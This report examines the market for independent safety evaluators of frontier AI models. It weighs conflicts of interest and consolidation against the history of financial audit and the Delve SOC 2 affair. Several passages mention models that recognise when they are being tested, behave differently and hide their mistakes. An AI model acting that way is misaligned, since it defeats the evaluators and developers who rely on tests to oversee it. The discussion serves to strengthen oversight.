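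An alliance with two rivals gives Accenture less reason to favour either of them. It could make Accenture more willing to criticise one, since its consultants could sell the other's model. But Accenture would still lose sales if its findings made customers nervous about AI in general. If it evaluated both developers, it would also know about faults in their unreleased models while it advised clients on whose models to buy. It would need to keep its evaluators separate from its sales staff, and outsiders would find that separation hard to check.

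There is less evidence on Deloitte. Anthropic's *Service partners* lists it among the firms that have helped customers use Claude, in financial services and in healthcare and life sciences, but doesn't give the value of the work. The list omits Accenture, which has a much larger alliance with Anthropic, so a firm's absence from it doesn't show that the firm has no ties to Anthropic.

At most three of these five firms could therefore evaluate Anthropic without having a commercial alliance with it, and at most four could do the same for OpenAI. If EY, KPMG or PwC audits Anthropic's accounts, at most two of the five would have neither an alliance with it nor an audit role. A developer that wanted one firm to evaluate all six signatories would also have to rule out Accenture and Deloitte, because each has an alliance with at least one signatory.

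The choice can shrink further as a developer prepares for its evaluation. Suppose Brackley Labs considers the same five firms. Accenture and PwC help other companies install Wren, and Deloitte audits Brackley's accounts. Brackley then pays EY to help write the safety controls it has promised to have in place by the end of January. KPMG is now the only one of the five with no other business connected to Brackley. KPMG can charge more because it knows this, and Brackley has a strong reason not to give it any consulting work.

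### What the rules forbid and what only looks bad

American independence rules would stop Deloitte from designing Brackley's financial information systems while it audited the accounts. Testing AI controls is a different service, and EY already offers it to audit clients. Readers might still worry that Deloitte would evaluate Wren too leniently to protect its audit fees.

Accenture has the most visible commercial ties in the table, but the rules for financial auditors don't apply to it. The accounting profession's independence rules would cover EY's work for Brackley if EY signed an attestation report, but the Accord doesn't require one.

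EY would also be judging controls it had helped to write. Desai argues that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" in such a case. But since the Accord doesn't define independence, Brackley could hire EY anyway and say it had kept its promise. A reader who knew about EY's earlier work could discount the report, but the Accord doesn't require anyone to disclose that work.

### When evaluators miss the same flaw

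A market could fail even without conflicts of interest if everyone relied on the same faulty test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, and that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the state of the science.

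Suppose the models of all six developers tend to hide their mistakes, and any one testing method has a 20 per cent chance of missing this. On average, the flaw will escape notice at 1.2 of the six developers, whether or not they all use the same method. But if one firm tests every model in the same way, there is a one in five chance that nobody finds the flaw, compared with less than one in 15,000 if six unrelated methods are used. With unrelated methods, somebody would almost certainly find the flaw in at least one developer's model, and the other developers could then look for it in their own.

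Hiring more evaluators for a single model helps much less if they think alike. Three evaluators with unrelated methods, each with a 20 per cent chance of missing a flaw, would all miss it 0.8 per cent of the time. But they might share a blind spot, such as assuming that the model can't recognise their tests. If that blind spot accounts for half of each one's 20 per cent risk, the chance that all three miss the flaw rises to about 10 per cent.

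These figures are invented, and the danger of shared errors among frontier evaluators is an inference. There is good evidence that some models recognise tests and behave differently when they do, which is one way such errors could arise. A model that had learned to recognise one firm's style of testing could make that firm's results misleading at every developer that used it.

Firms with different owners can still use the same methods. Two small laboratories might use the same public benchmark and hire people who trained together, while a large firm could pay two teams to attack a model in different ways. The number of firms is therefore only a rough guide to the number of independent checks, but it is still useful because a firm that has built an expensive test has a reason to use it for every client.

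### A firm too important to drop

A dominant evaluator could also become too important to punish. Suppose one firm evaluates five of the six signatories and is found to have hidden a serious flaw. Barring it would leave five developers without their main outside evaluator until other firms could hire and train enough staff, so the government might settle for a fine and a promise to improve. This is a prediction, since nobody has yet had to decide whether to bar an evaluator of frontier models. The Accord also gives nobody the power to bar one.

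This possibility weakens DeAngelo's argument that a large firm's other clients keep it honest. In the earlier example, an evaluator with clients worth $10 million each needed more than $30 million of other business at stake to have a reason to report the flaw. An evaluator with six such clients has $50 million of other business, but if its rivals have room for only two of those clients, it can lose only $20 million and would gain by hiding the flaw.

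A shortage of evaluators can also protect an honest one. If Brackley can't find a replacement, it is less likely to drop its evaluator over a bad report. If that risk fell from the 30 per cent in the earlier example to 5 per cent, the evaluator would gain by being honest as long as dishonesty could cost it more than $5 million of other business.

The Accord weakens this protection because it sets no qualifications for evaluators, so Brackley could replace a strict one with almost anyone. A concentrated market without entry standards could therefore leave developers that want a credible report with no alternative after a scandal, while still offering plenty of lenient evaluators to those that want an easy one.

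### Who controls the evidence

Developers' control over evidence is the best documented of these problems, and it can occur without a dominant evaluator. For example, Anthropic made cuts to METR's November report, and METR said some of them were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

METR had a better experience in its exercise with four developers earlier in the year. It gained access to their most capable internal models and stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. The difference suggests that developers will cut more as evaluators investigate more sensitive subjects. It doesn't prove that Anthropic has become more secretive, because the later study dealt with how Anthropic does its research, which a competitor would want to know.

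A larger evaluator that every developer needed might be able to demand the same publication rights from each and refuse to work without them. But a firm that also sold the developers' models might not want to use that power. There is little evidence either way because Accenture, the evaluator with the most commercial influence, has only just begun evaluating.

Concentration would do clearer damage by eliminating second opinions. METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about what the removed evidence meant. Another evaluator with access to the same records might have reached a different conclusion, and could have said so publicly without revealing the evidence. If one firm did all the confidential work, nobody else outside the developer would have the access needed to challenge its conclusions.

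### What could happen to small evaluators

A large firm can weaken its competitors without buying them, by hiring their specialists. Suppose a fifteen-person laboratory has three people who know how to look for deception in a model's training records. If a consultancy hires all three at double their pay, the laboratory may have to turn down its next assignment even though it still has twelve staff. This wouldn't count as a merger under American merger guidelines, and the concentration index wouldn't change until the laboratory lost work.

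How much this would hurt the public depends on where the next evaluators come from. If Anthropic and Accenture spend much of their planned investment on training newcomers, everyone could benefit, because some of those people will later leave for other evaluation organizations. If they mostly hire people who already do the work, they could weaken the specialists while adding few new evaluators. It is too early to know which they will do.

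A firm that buys an evaluator could also steer it towards more profitable work. Suppose a start-up earns $5 million from each of two developers for studying deception in their models. Its new owner sees that 500 retailers would each pay $40,000 for a standard check of their customer service agents. The retail work would bring in twice as much money and require fewer rare skills. The owner might stop replacing people who left the research team, which would then shrink without anyone having to close it.

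Faculty's experience so far doesn't support this prediction, because its frontier work has become more prominent since Accenture bought it. That is only one case, less than a year old, and Anthropic's money makes frontier work unusually attractive to Accenture. An evaluator whose developer clients paid little or nothing could face much more pressure to move away from frontier work.

Small developers could suffer as well. Desai warns that a process too expensive for smaller companies would leave gaps across the market. A dominant evaluator might design its process around Google and OpenAI and see little reason to offer a cheaper version to companies with forty employees. Some of those companies might then release their models without any outside check.

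### The case for scale

Staffing is the strongest argument for large evaluators. Putting a six-person team like METR's inside each of the six signatories would take 36 people, not counting anyone who designs tests, manages the work or covers for absent colleagues. A fifteen-person evaluator could staff two teams and have three people left for other work. A large firm could staff all six if it found enough people with the right skills, and could move people quickly when a developer reported an incident.

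A large firm couldn't move its staff freely between developers. Someone who read Anthropic's training records on Monday couldn't reasonably start at OpenAI on Tuesday, because both companies would worry about leaks. The firm would need separate teams with strict limits on what they told each other. Those limits would also make it harder for the firm to use what it had learned at one developer to protect another, which is one of the main attractions of having a single evaluator.

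Secure facilities are a weaker reason to prefer large firms, at least for embedded work. METR uses Anthropic's offices and equipment, so it didn't need to build its own secure site, but it does its most sensitive work on the machines of the company it is assessing. A large firm could afford a site where it stored its own records and ran its own tests, which would better protect it if a developer suddenly withdrew access. Developers might still refuse to let an unreleased model's weights leave their own buildings.

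Large evaluators could also make results easier to compare. If one firm gave every developer's model the same test under the same conditions, readers could see which models did worse. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, argues that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But the evaluator would have to vary or conceal some questions, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. METR's exercise with four developers suggests that an evaluator doesn't have to be a giant firm to use the same process with several developers.

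A large evaluator can also better afford to lose a client, as long as it doesn't depend on selling that client's models. If it has six similar clients and no other income, losing one costs it a sixth of its revenue. By this standard, a firm that evaluated all six developers and sold nothing else to them could better afford to lose one than Accenture could, even if it were a hundredth of Accenture's size.

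Cost is harder to weigh. Suppose a good test for sabotage costs $3 million to build. Six evaluators would spend $18 million building one each, while a single firm could build one and use it for every developer, saving $15 million. The extra money would be mostly wasted if the six tests worked in much the same way, but it might be well worth spending if they worked differently, because they would have a much better chance of catching a model that could fool one of them.

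Evaluators could get some of these savings without merging. For example, several could share a secure site and a set of basic tests, while each designed its own harder tests and wrote its own report. They would have to agree on who paid for the site, and a weakness in the shared tests could still mislead all of them. But each could publicly disagree with the others, and a developer that lost confidence in one could switch to another.

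## What does the record of financial audit predict?

The history of financial audit gives good reason to expect that consolidation would leave AI developers with few evaluators to choose from, and that governments would hesitate to punish the ones that remained. It gives much less reason to expect worse testing, because when large accounting firms took over small ones, audits of the small firms' clients generally improved. But those buyers were already experts in auditing, whereas Accenture bought Faculty partly to gain skills it lacked.

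### How eight audit firms became four

In 1988 eight firms audited companies that made 98 per cent of all sales by American public companies. By 2002 four firms audited companies that made 99 per cent of those sales. *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) traces what happened in between. The US Congress ordered the study from GAO, its investigative agency, now called the Government Accountability Office.

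Ernst & Whinney merged with Arthur Young, the auditor in the Osborne case, in June 1989. Two months later Deloitte Haskins & Sells joined Touche Ross. In 1998 Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand became PricewaterhouseCoopers, which left five large firms. Two other planned mergers could have reduced the number faster, but Arthur Andersen and Price Waterhouse abandoned theirs in 1989, and Ernst & Young and KPMG withdrew theirs after American and European competition authorities began to study it.

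Partners told GAO that their clients were expanding abroad and wanted auditors with offices in the same countries. Merging was quicker than opening new offices. The firms also needed money for computers and training, and as partnerships they couldn't raise it by selling shares.

Small AI evaluators also need capital, but they face little pressure to follow clients around the world. There are few frontier developers, and they do most of their sensitive work in a handful of places. One good team in San Francisco could serve both Anthropic and OpenAI, so evaluation may consolidate more slowly than audit did.

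### Andersen and Enron

The fifth large firm, Arthur Andersen, disappeared without a merger. It had approved the accounts of Enron, an energy trading company in Houston that filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. When Andersen's partners discussed in February 2001 whether to keep Enron as a client, they thought its fees could reach $100 million a year.

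DeAngelo's theory that an auditor's other clients keep it honest would have predicted a tougher audit of Enron. Andersen earned about $9 billion worldwide in 2001, and Enron provided less than 1 per cent of that. But the partners in Houston depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did. The case shows that a few partners can put a very large firm at risk for one client, though one failure can't refute a theory about how auditors usually behave. Accenture's size therefore doesn't guarantee that Faculty can be trusted.

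Andersen employees destroyed Enron documents, and in March 2002 federal prosecutors indicted the whole firm for obstruction of justice. Clients, partners and staff left in large numbers, and the firm collapsed within months. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005.

GAO followed 1,085 of Andersen's public company clients that changed auditors between October 2001 and December 2002. About 87 per cent went to the four remaining large firms, and only one company with assets above $5 billion chose a smaller firm. Punishing Andersen made its largest competitors more powerful and raised the market's concentration index to 2,566, far above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. GAO couldn't establish how much influence the Justice Department's competition lawyers had on the decision to indict Andersen.

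Prosecutors were gentler with KPMG in 2005, when it admitted helping wealthy clients evade tax through fraudulent shelters. They agreed to drop the criminal charge if KPMG paid $456 million, accepted an outside monitor and kept to the other terms of the settlement. A conviction could have left only three large auditors. The case somewhat supports the prediction that a government would hesitate to bar a dominant AI evaluator, although settling also spared the prosecutors a trial.

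### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. Its main changes for auditors were these:

- A new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects and disciplines the auditors of public companies. The profession had largely policed itself before.
- Auditors may not sell certain services to companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems and internal audit.
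- A company's audit committee, not its managers, hires, pays and oversees the auditor, and has to approve any other work the auditor does for the company.
- The partner in charge of an audit has to hand it over after five years.
- A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.

The Act didn't stop accounting firms from consulting for companies they don't audit. Consulting had grown from 11 per cent of the large firms' revenue in 1975 to 45 per cent in 1998, according to GAO. By 2003 all of the Big Four except Deloitte had sold or spun off much of their consulting business, but those three firms later rebuilt it.

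### Do large firms audit better?

Clients of large auditors publish more reliable accounts than clients of small ones, but the large auditors' clients also tend to be bigger, more profitable and better organised, and might have produced reliable accounts with any auditor. A fair test of whether large auditors make accounts more reliable has to compare similar companies.

In 2011, Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang paired clients of Big Four firms with similar clients of smaller firms and compared them on three indirect measures of audit quality. The first was discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates rather than on cash received or paid. The other two were the return that investors demanded for holding the company's shares and the accuracy of analysts' forecasts. After matching, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the three.

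DeFond, Erkens and Zhang (2017), in *Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect?*, suspected that this result depended on how the researchers matched companies. ("Big N" means the largest firms, however many there were at the time.) Matching requires choices, such as how similar two companies must be to count as a pair and whether one company can serve in several pairs. DeFond and his co-authors tried random combinations of these choices, kept those that made the two groups of clients comparable, and applied four common measures of quality. Most combinations showed an advantage for large firms on most of the measures.

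The later study is more convincing because it doesn't rest on a single set of methodological choices. Large firms probably do audit somewhat better, but the advantage is small enough to disappear under some reasonable methods. Establishing anything similar for AI evaluators would be much harder, because audit researchers can draw on thousands of companies a year, while the White House Accord has only six signatories. If a large evaluator worked for the two most careful developers and found few problems, nobody could tell whether it had tested badly or its clients had built safer models.

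### What happens when a large firm takes over a small one?

Takeovers of small audit firms allow a better test, because the clients get a new auditor without choosing one. *Big N Auditors and Audit Quality* (Jiang, Wang and Wang, 2019) identified 331 companies that moved to one of the largest firms because it had acquired their existing auditor. The study compared the change at these companies with the change at other companies over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of anything that altered all audits at once, such as a new accounting rule.

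Audit quality improved at the 331 companies after the takeover. Mergers among smaller firms had little effect, so the improvement seems to depend on something about the largest firms, not just on a firm getting bigger.

*How Big-4 Firms Improve Audit Quality* compares audits by the same partner for the same private company before and after the partner moved from a smaller firm to a Big Four one. It suggests that the large firms' audits were better because the firms recruited partners who were already better than their peers, the partners learned more after they arrived, and the firms gave them stronger incentives and monitored them more closely.

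Accenture's purchase of Faculty only partly resembles these cases. Accenture can afford to recruit good evaluators, and it may review Faculty's reports more carefully than a small company would. But a partner who joined a Big Four firm could learn from thousands of experienced auditors. Faculty's staff probably know more about testing frontier models than anyone else at Accenture, so they would have to do most of the teaching. A senior Accenture reviewer could notice that a report lacked evidence or contradicted itself, but might not know that the model had recognised that it was being tested.

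The parallel would be closer if a well-established frontier evaluator, such as METR, took over a weaker one. It would also be closer if an accounting firm bought a small company that checks controls over business software, because the firm would know that work well.

The studies don't cover mergers between the largest firms. GAO looked for research linking consolidation among those firms to changes in audit quality or independence and found none. The good results from takeovers of small firms are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if, for example, Accenture merged with another large evaluator of frontier models.

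### Does consulting income weaken audits?

Accountants distinguish between independence in fact and independence in appearance, and the rules require both. An auditor who is paid well for consulting might still judge the accounts honestly, and so be independent in fact. But if investors doubt the auditor's honesty, the auditor has lost independence in appearance, and the audit is less useful to them.

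The early evidence on independence in fact is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) examined the fees that 3,074 American companies disclosed in early 2001. Companies that paid their auditors proportionately more for non-audit services had larger discretionary accruals and were more likely to meet or just beat analysts' forecasts, a possible sign that managers had adjusted the figures. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied 1,158 companies in financial distress and found no connection between fees for non-audit services and an auditor's willingness to warn that a company might not survive.

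These results can both be right. A warning that a company may fail is public, and an auditor who wrongly withholds one may soon face angry creditors. Accepting an optimistic estimate of how many customers will pay their bills is a judgement that few outsiders will ever examine. If consulting income influences auditors, it probably influences such judgements more than it influences warnings. Many of an AI evaluator's decisions are similar judgements, such as whether to call a fault "occasional" or "serious".

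The same fee disclosures also provide evidence on whether auditors appear independent. Frankel and his co-authors found that share prices fell slightly when companies disclosed paying their auditors high fees for other services, which suggests that some investors trusted those companies' accounts less.

More recent studies look at all of an accounting firm's consulting, including work for companies it doesn't audit. *Client Consulting Opportunities and the Reemergence of Big 4 Consulting Practices* summarises two of them. Lisic and colleagues (2019) found that growth in a firm's total consulting revenue after Sarbanes-Oxley had no significant effect on the quality of its audits or on how investors perceived them. Donelson and colleagues (2020) studied the Big Four's purchases of consultancies and found mixed evidence on audit quality.

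This is little comfort in Accenture's case. Sarbanes-Oxley bars auditors from selling their audit clients the services that create the worst conflicts of interest, so the later studies mostly measure the effects of consulting that is still allowed. No such law covers AI evaluation. According to the summary, this research also doesn't account for how much consulting work each client might offer. An average across thousands of clients could hide a serious effect at a few of them, and Anthropic would be one of those few because its models support an entire Accenture business group.

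### What official reviews concluded

GAO's 2003 study found no evidence that concentration had weakened price competition. GAO built a simple model in which companies choose auditors purely on price. The model predicted that the Big Four would audit 64 per cent of the companies in the sample, and they audited 62.2 per cent. A market with strong price competition could therefore be about as concentrated as the real one.

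Large companies had few choices of auditor. In GAO's survey, 130 of 147 said they wouldn't consider a firm outside the Big Four, and 137 of 145 said they had three or fewer options if they wanted to switch. Specialisation reduced the choice further, since in some industries two firms audited well over 70 per cent of all assets. Independence rules can then eliminate one of the two, because a company that uses a firm for internal audit can't also hire it as its outside auditor.

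Five years later little had changed. GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) concluded that concentration did not call for immediate action. According to survey results quoted by the legal research blog beSpacific, 82 per cent of large companies still saw three or fewer choices of auditor, and about 60 per cent thought there was too little competition. But the journalist Arvind Hickman reported that GAO did not find that concentration was raising fees.

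British authorities were more worried. In 2013 the Competition Commission found that auditors of large listed companies competed to satisfy managers more than shareholders, and it later required those companies to invite bids for their audits at least every ten years. Its successor, the Competition and Markets Authority, returned to the subject after the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018. At the time, the Big Four audited 97 per cent of the 350 largest companies on the London market. In 2019 the authority recommended that the Big Four run their audit and consulting businesses separately, and that most large companies appoint two auditors, at least one from outside the Big Four.

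The US and Britain had similar audit markets, but GAO concentrated on choice and price, while the British reviews also examined whom auditors were trying to please. That question is more useful for AI evaluation, where some of the best evaluators charge developers nothing. A merger that didn't change prices could still leave the public with evaluators who cared mainly about developers' approval.

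### What inspectors find in audits

PCAOB inspectors review parts of selected audits and report a "Part I.A deficiency" when the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. In 2025 they reviewed parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the deficiency rates for the six largest American firms.

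| Firm | Deficient audits, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits reviewed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

These rates don't describe a typical audit, because inspectors choose most of the audits they review based on risk. A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. The PCAOB (2026) reports that all three deficient Deloitte audits involved weaknesses in how the firm had tested revenue or the controls over it. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed at these six firms in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. The Center represents auditors and wants to reassure readers, but the distinction between a deficient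 audit and incorrect accounts is fair.

The Big Four did much better than the next two firms, which fits the view that the largest firms audit better. But size doesn't explain the whole pattern. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, reports a rate of 18 per cent for American firms that audit more than 100 public companies but belong to no global network. That is well below the rates for BDO and Grant Thornton, which belong to such networks.

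Audits also may not have improved as much as the table suggests. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that they did. He puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 at 1 in 14,000. He also notes that the PCAOB dated its four reports up to nine weeks apart, although it had dated the previous year's reports on the same day. He thinks the most likely explanation is that some firms persuaded the PCAOB's board, or possibly the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, to remove findings that inspectors had proposed. He acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

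His calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether audits improved or inspectors became more lenient. Two other facts weaken his case. He measures the trend from 2022, when the Big Four's combined rate was 26 per cent, but it had been only 12 per cent in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), which makes a fall to 8 per cent less surprising. The rate for the American firms outside the global networks also fell, from 52 to 18 per cent, and lobbying by the Big Four wouldn't explain that. Either a general relaxation of inspections or a general improvement in audits would explain both falls.

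EY attributes its own result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, but the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said in October that the board was still trying to identify the causes. Results elsewhere don't point to an improvement across the profession. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that inspection findings got worse in 2025, according to a survey of regulators in 52 jurisdictions.

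### The audit regulator in 2026

The PCAOB is smaller and less aggressive than it was two years ago. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. Logothetis, who became chair in February 2026, is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Kramer argues that, because EY's inspection results improved the most, the PCAOB and the SEC should say whether former EY partners stayed out of any dispute over the firm's inspection.

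The PCAOB's budget has fallen from about $400 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026, and the board planned to cut its staff from 864 to 817 by the end of the year (PCAOB, *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*). The board has approved $350 million for 2027, subject to SEC approval, and intends to direct enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). Enforcement had already slowed in 2025, when the board completed 28 cases against auditors before the previous chair left in July and five afterwards (Cornerstone Research, *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*, 2026).

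Other changes would leave the public with less information. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, describes a plan to inspect firms' quality-control systems instead of looking for deficiencies in particular audits. The plan has a sensible rationale, because a good system should prevent errors in audits that nobody inspects. But the law keeps criticisms of quality control secret unless the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months, as the PCAOB's report on KPMG explains. A firm with serious quality-control weaknesses could therefore have a nearly empty public report.

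In June the board also proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest auditors to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it announced that it would close its office for investors (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). Financial audit has the best-developed supervision of any assurance market, and one change of government weakened it considerably. A future regulator of AI evaluators would be vulnerable to the same pressure, probably more so while it was new.

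### How closely does AI evaluation resemble audit?

Financial auditors work to detailed standards, so a second accountant can judge from the file whether the first one had enough evidence. AI evaluation has standards for parts of the work, but none specifies how much testing would justify concluding that a model isn't hiding its aims from its developer.

Nobody inspects the evaluators of frontier models either. The nearest thing so far is criticism from people such as Bak-Coleman, who can read only what evaluators choose to disclose. METR and Apollo are unusually frank about the limits on their access, and on that point their reports are more informative than an ordinary audit opinion, which uses almost the same wording for every company. But the reports don't show whether the evaluators used their access well.

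When a company finds a serious error in its old accounts, it has to publish a corrected version, called a restatement, and readers can then ask why the auditor missed the error. A developer has no similar duty to correct a safety finding and may simply replace the model, after which few people have a reason to revisit the old report. But outsiders can test a released model, whereas nobody outside a company can repeat its audit. If independent researchers easily got Wren to help with a biological weapon, they would embarrass an evaluator who had reported that the model couldn't. This check doesn't work for models that developers use only internally, or for conclusions that rest on evidence the developer has removed.

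Investors also have weaker claims against AI evaluators than against auditors, since evaluators can refuse to let a developer cite them when it sells shares. The evidence from audit comes from a market in which large firms had several reasons to be honest. A large AI evaluator with no inspectors and less fear of lawsuits might not behave as well as a large auditor, even if it were equally competent.

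### What to expect if AI evaluation consolidates

The safest prediction is that consolidation would leave developers with less choice of evaluator. GAO measured this loss of choice in financial audit twice, five years apart, and British authorities found much the same. If only a few firms evaluated frontier models, a developer that had to replace one would probably have no more than two or three qualified alternatives, and fewer after excluding those with conflicting business interests. A government would also probably settle with a dominant evaluator rather than put it out of business, though two American prosecutions are thin evidence for this.

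Takeovers of small evaluators are somewhat more likely to help than to harm ordinary work on controls and documentation, if the buyer already does such work well. For tests of deception, sabotage and other behaviour that few people know how to detect, the audit studies don't support a confident prediction either way. Much would depend on whether the specialists stayed after the sale.

Consulting ties will probably reduce public trust in evaluators somewhat, whether or not they affect the findings. It is harder to predict whether they would also bias the findings, because the most reassuring audit research comes from the years after Congress banned the worst combinations of services, whereas Accenture is free to combine evaluation with almost any service.

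## What happened when accountants and vendors audited software security?

Accountants and specialist assessors have approved the security of several companies that suffered serious breaches soon afterwards. As in AI evaluation, the company being examined usually chose and paid its examiner. Web browser makers imposed the toughest discipline. They relied on the examiners' reports, didn't need the companies' money, and could put a company out of business by refusing to trust it. No reader of frontier model evaluations has that much power yet.

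### How an accountant examines security

American software companies commonly use a SOC 2 report to convince business customers that their data will be safe. A payroll company that wants one, for example, first describes its system and lists its controls, such as removing employees' access within a day of their leaving. Its managers sign a statement that the description is accurate and the controls work.

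The accountant then designs tests. If 80 people left during the six months under examination, the accountant might pick 25 of them and compare their leaving dates with the access records. If one person kept access for nine days after leaving, the accountant lists this as an exception and decides whether it is serious enough to change the overall opinion. These tests are part of a Type II report, which covers how the controls worked over a period. A Type I report covers only their design on a single date.

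A Type II report describes each control, how the accountant tested it and what the test found, but many customers don't read it that closely. Clarence Chio, who runs the company Coverbase, argues that once a supplier hands over its report, "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on". If customers only check that a report exists, the supplier has little reason to pay for a thorough one.

### What automation did to the market

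Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that prepare companies for a SOC 2 examination. The tools connect to a client's systems and collect evidence automatically, so the client doesn't have to send the accountant dozens of screenshots. Accountants interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy welcome this, but they object to vendors advertising results in weeks or even hours, which pressures accountants to work at the same speed. The vendors answer that they have made the examinations cheaper and easier to get.

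Most vendors aren't accounting firms, so they can't sign the reports. Some refer their clients to a network of accountants, often small firms, which gives those accountants a reason to please the vendor. An accountant who finds serious faults at one client would normally risk losing one fee. But if a vendor that dislikes slow or critical examinations sent 90 of the accountant's 100 clients, the accountant could lose all 90 of those fees.

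The contracts between vendors and accountants can make this worse. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists terms that could breach the profession's ethics code. Some let the vendor set the accountant's fee or deadline, sit in on client meetings, or charge the accountant for access to evidence. Others forbid the accountant and the vendor to criticise each other. An accountant who can't do the work properly under such terms has to decline the engagement.

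Apollo Research accepted OpenAI's terms even though it considered them inadequate, and no professional code required it to refuse.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, promised to use AI to get companies through security examinations in days. It raised $32 million from investors in 2025. In March 2026 an anonymous former client accused Delve of writing the accountants' conclusions itself and using audit firms that signed whatever it sent them (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). Delve denies this.

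The accusation rests mainly on documents, including 494 draft SOC 2 reports, that Delve had left open to the public through an online spreadsheet. DeepDelver searched the drafts for a sentence describing a typical client's security software and found it in 493. Some drafts contained the accountant's tests and verdict before the client had described its system.

Shared wording alone is weak evidence, because many companies use the same tools and a client can reasonably start its description from a template. The test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type II drafts stated that the accountant couldn't test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left. Even if each company had a 90 per cent chance of keeping all its customers for the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 700 billion. The drafts also reported no significant staff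 changes at any company, and every draft was missing the same word from a sentence about security incidents.

Delve's strongest defence is that these were drafts. It says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, that clients can choose their own auditor, and that standard wording is normal on compliance platforms. DeepDelver compared some drafts with the reports that clients later published and found that the auditor had added only a signature. If that holds for most of the 494 drafts, either the auditors did no real testing or their tests confirmed every result Delve had already written.

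The price should have worried buyers too. Delve first quoted DeepDelver's company $15,000 for a SOC 2 report. When the company threatened to go to a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added certification to a second standard and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the client's systems. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the company never received the test, although the public security page that Delve generated for the company listed one.

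DeepDelver's account is one-sided and anonymous, and parts of it, such as claims about what particular executives knew, have little evidence behind them. Delve's founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, called it "a coordinated smear campaign" that took data out of context, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). But Delve also dropped substandard audit firms from its network and offered clients free new audits, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a university publication that summarises TechCrunch's reporting. Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory.

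The clients' customers don't seem to have caught the problem by reading the reports. Each customer normally saw one report at a time, and a single templated report looks like ordinary work. The pattern became visible only when someone had hundreds of reports to compare.

The affair may also leave the market more concentrated. DeepDelver estimates that two audit firms had handled more than 99 per cent of Delve's clients over six months, which meant many companies needed a replacement at once. In *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, Sacra expects the scandal to help established vendors such as Vanta. Most of Andersen's clients likewise moved to its largest competitors.

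### What the accountants did about it

The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, runs a peer review programme in which other accountants examine a SOC 2 firm's work once every three years (AICPA, *Peer Review Summary*, 2025). But a reviewer who opens a single SOC 2 file can easily miss a template, for the same reason that customers do.

In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers to look harder at firms that complete examinations implausibly fast. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the reviewer picks several files, often about five, from different partners and compares the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If these are identical across the files, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work didn't meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or pay an outsider to review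 its finished work.

This test is sensible and takes little effort. It would catch a firm that used one template for every client, though a dishonest firm could evade it by using software to vary the wording and sample sizes. Three years is also a long time when a firm can sign hundreds of reports in a few months.

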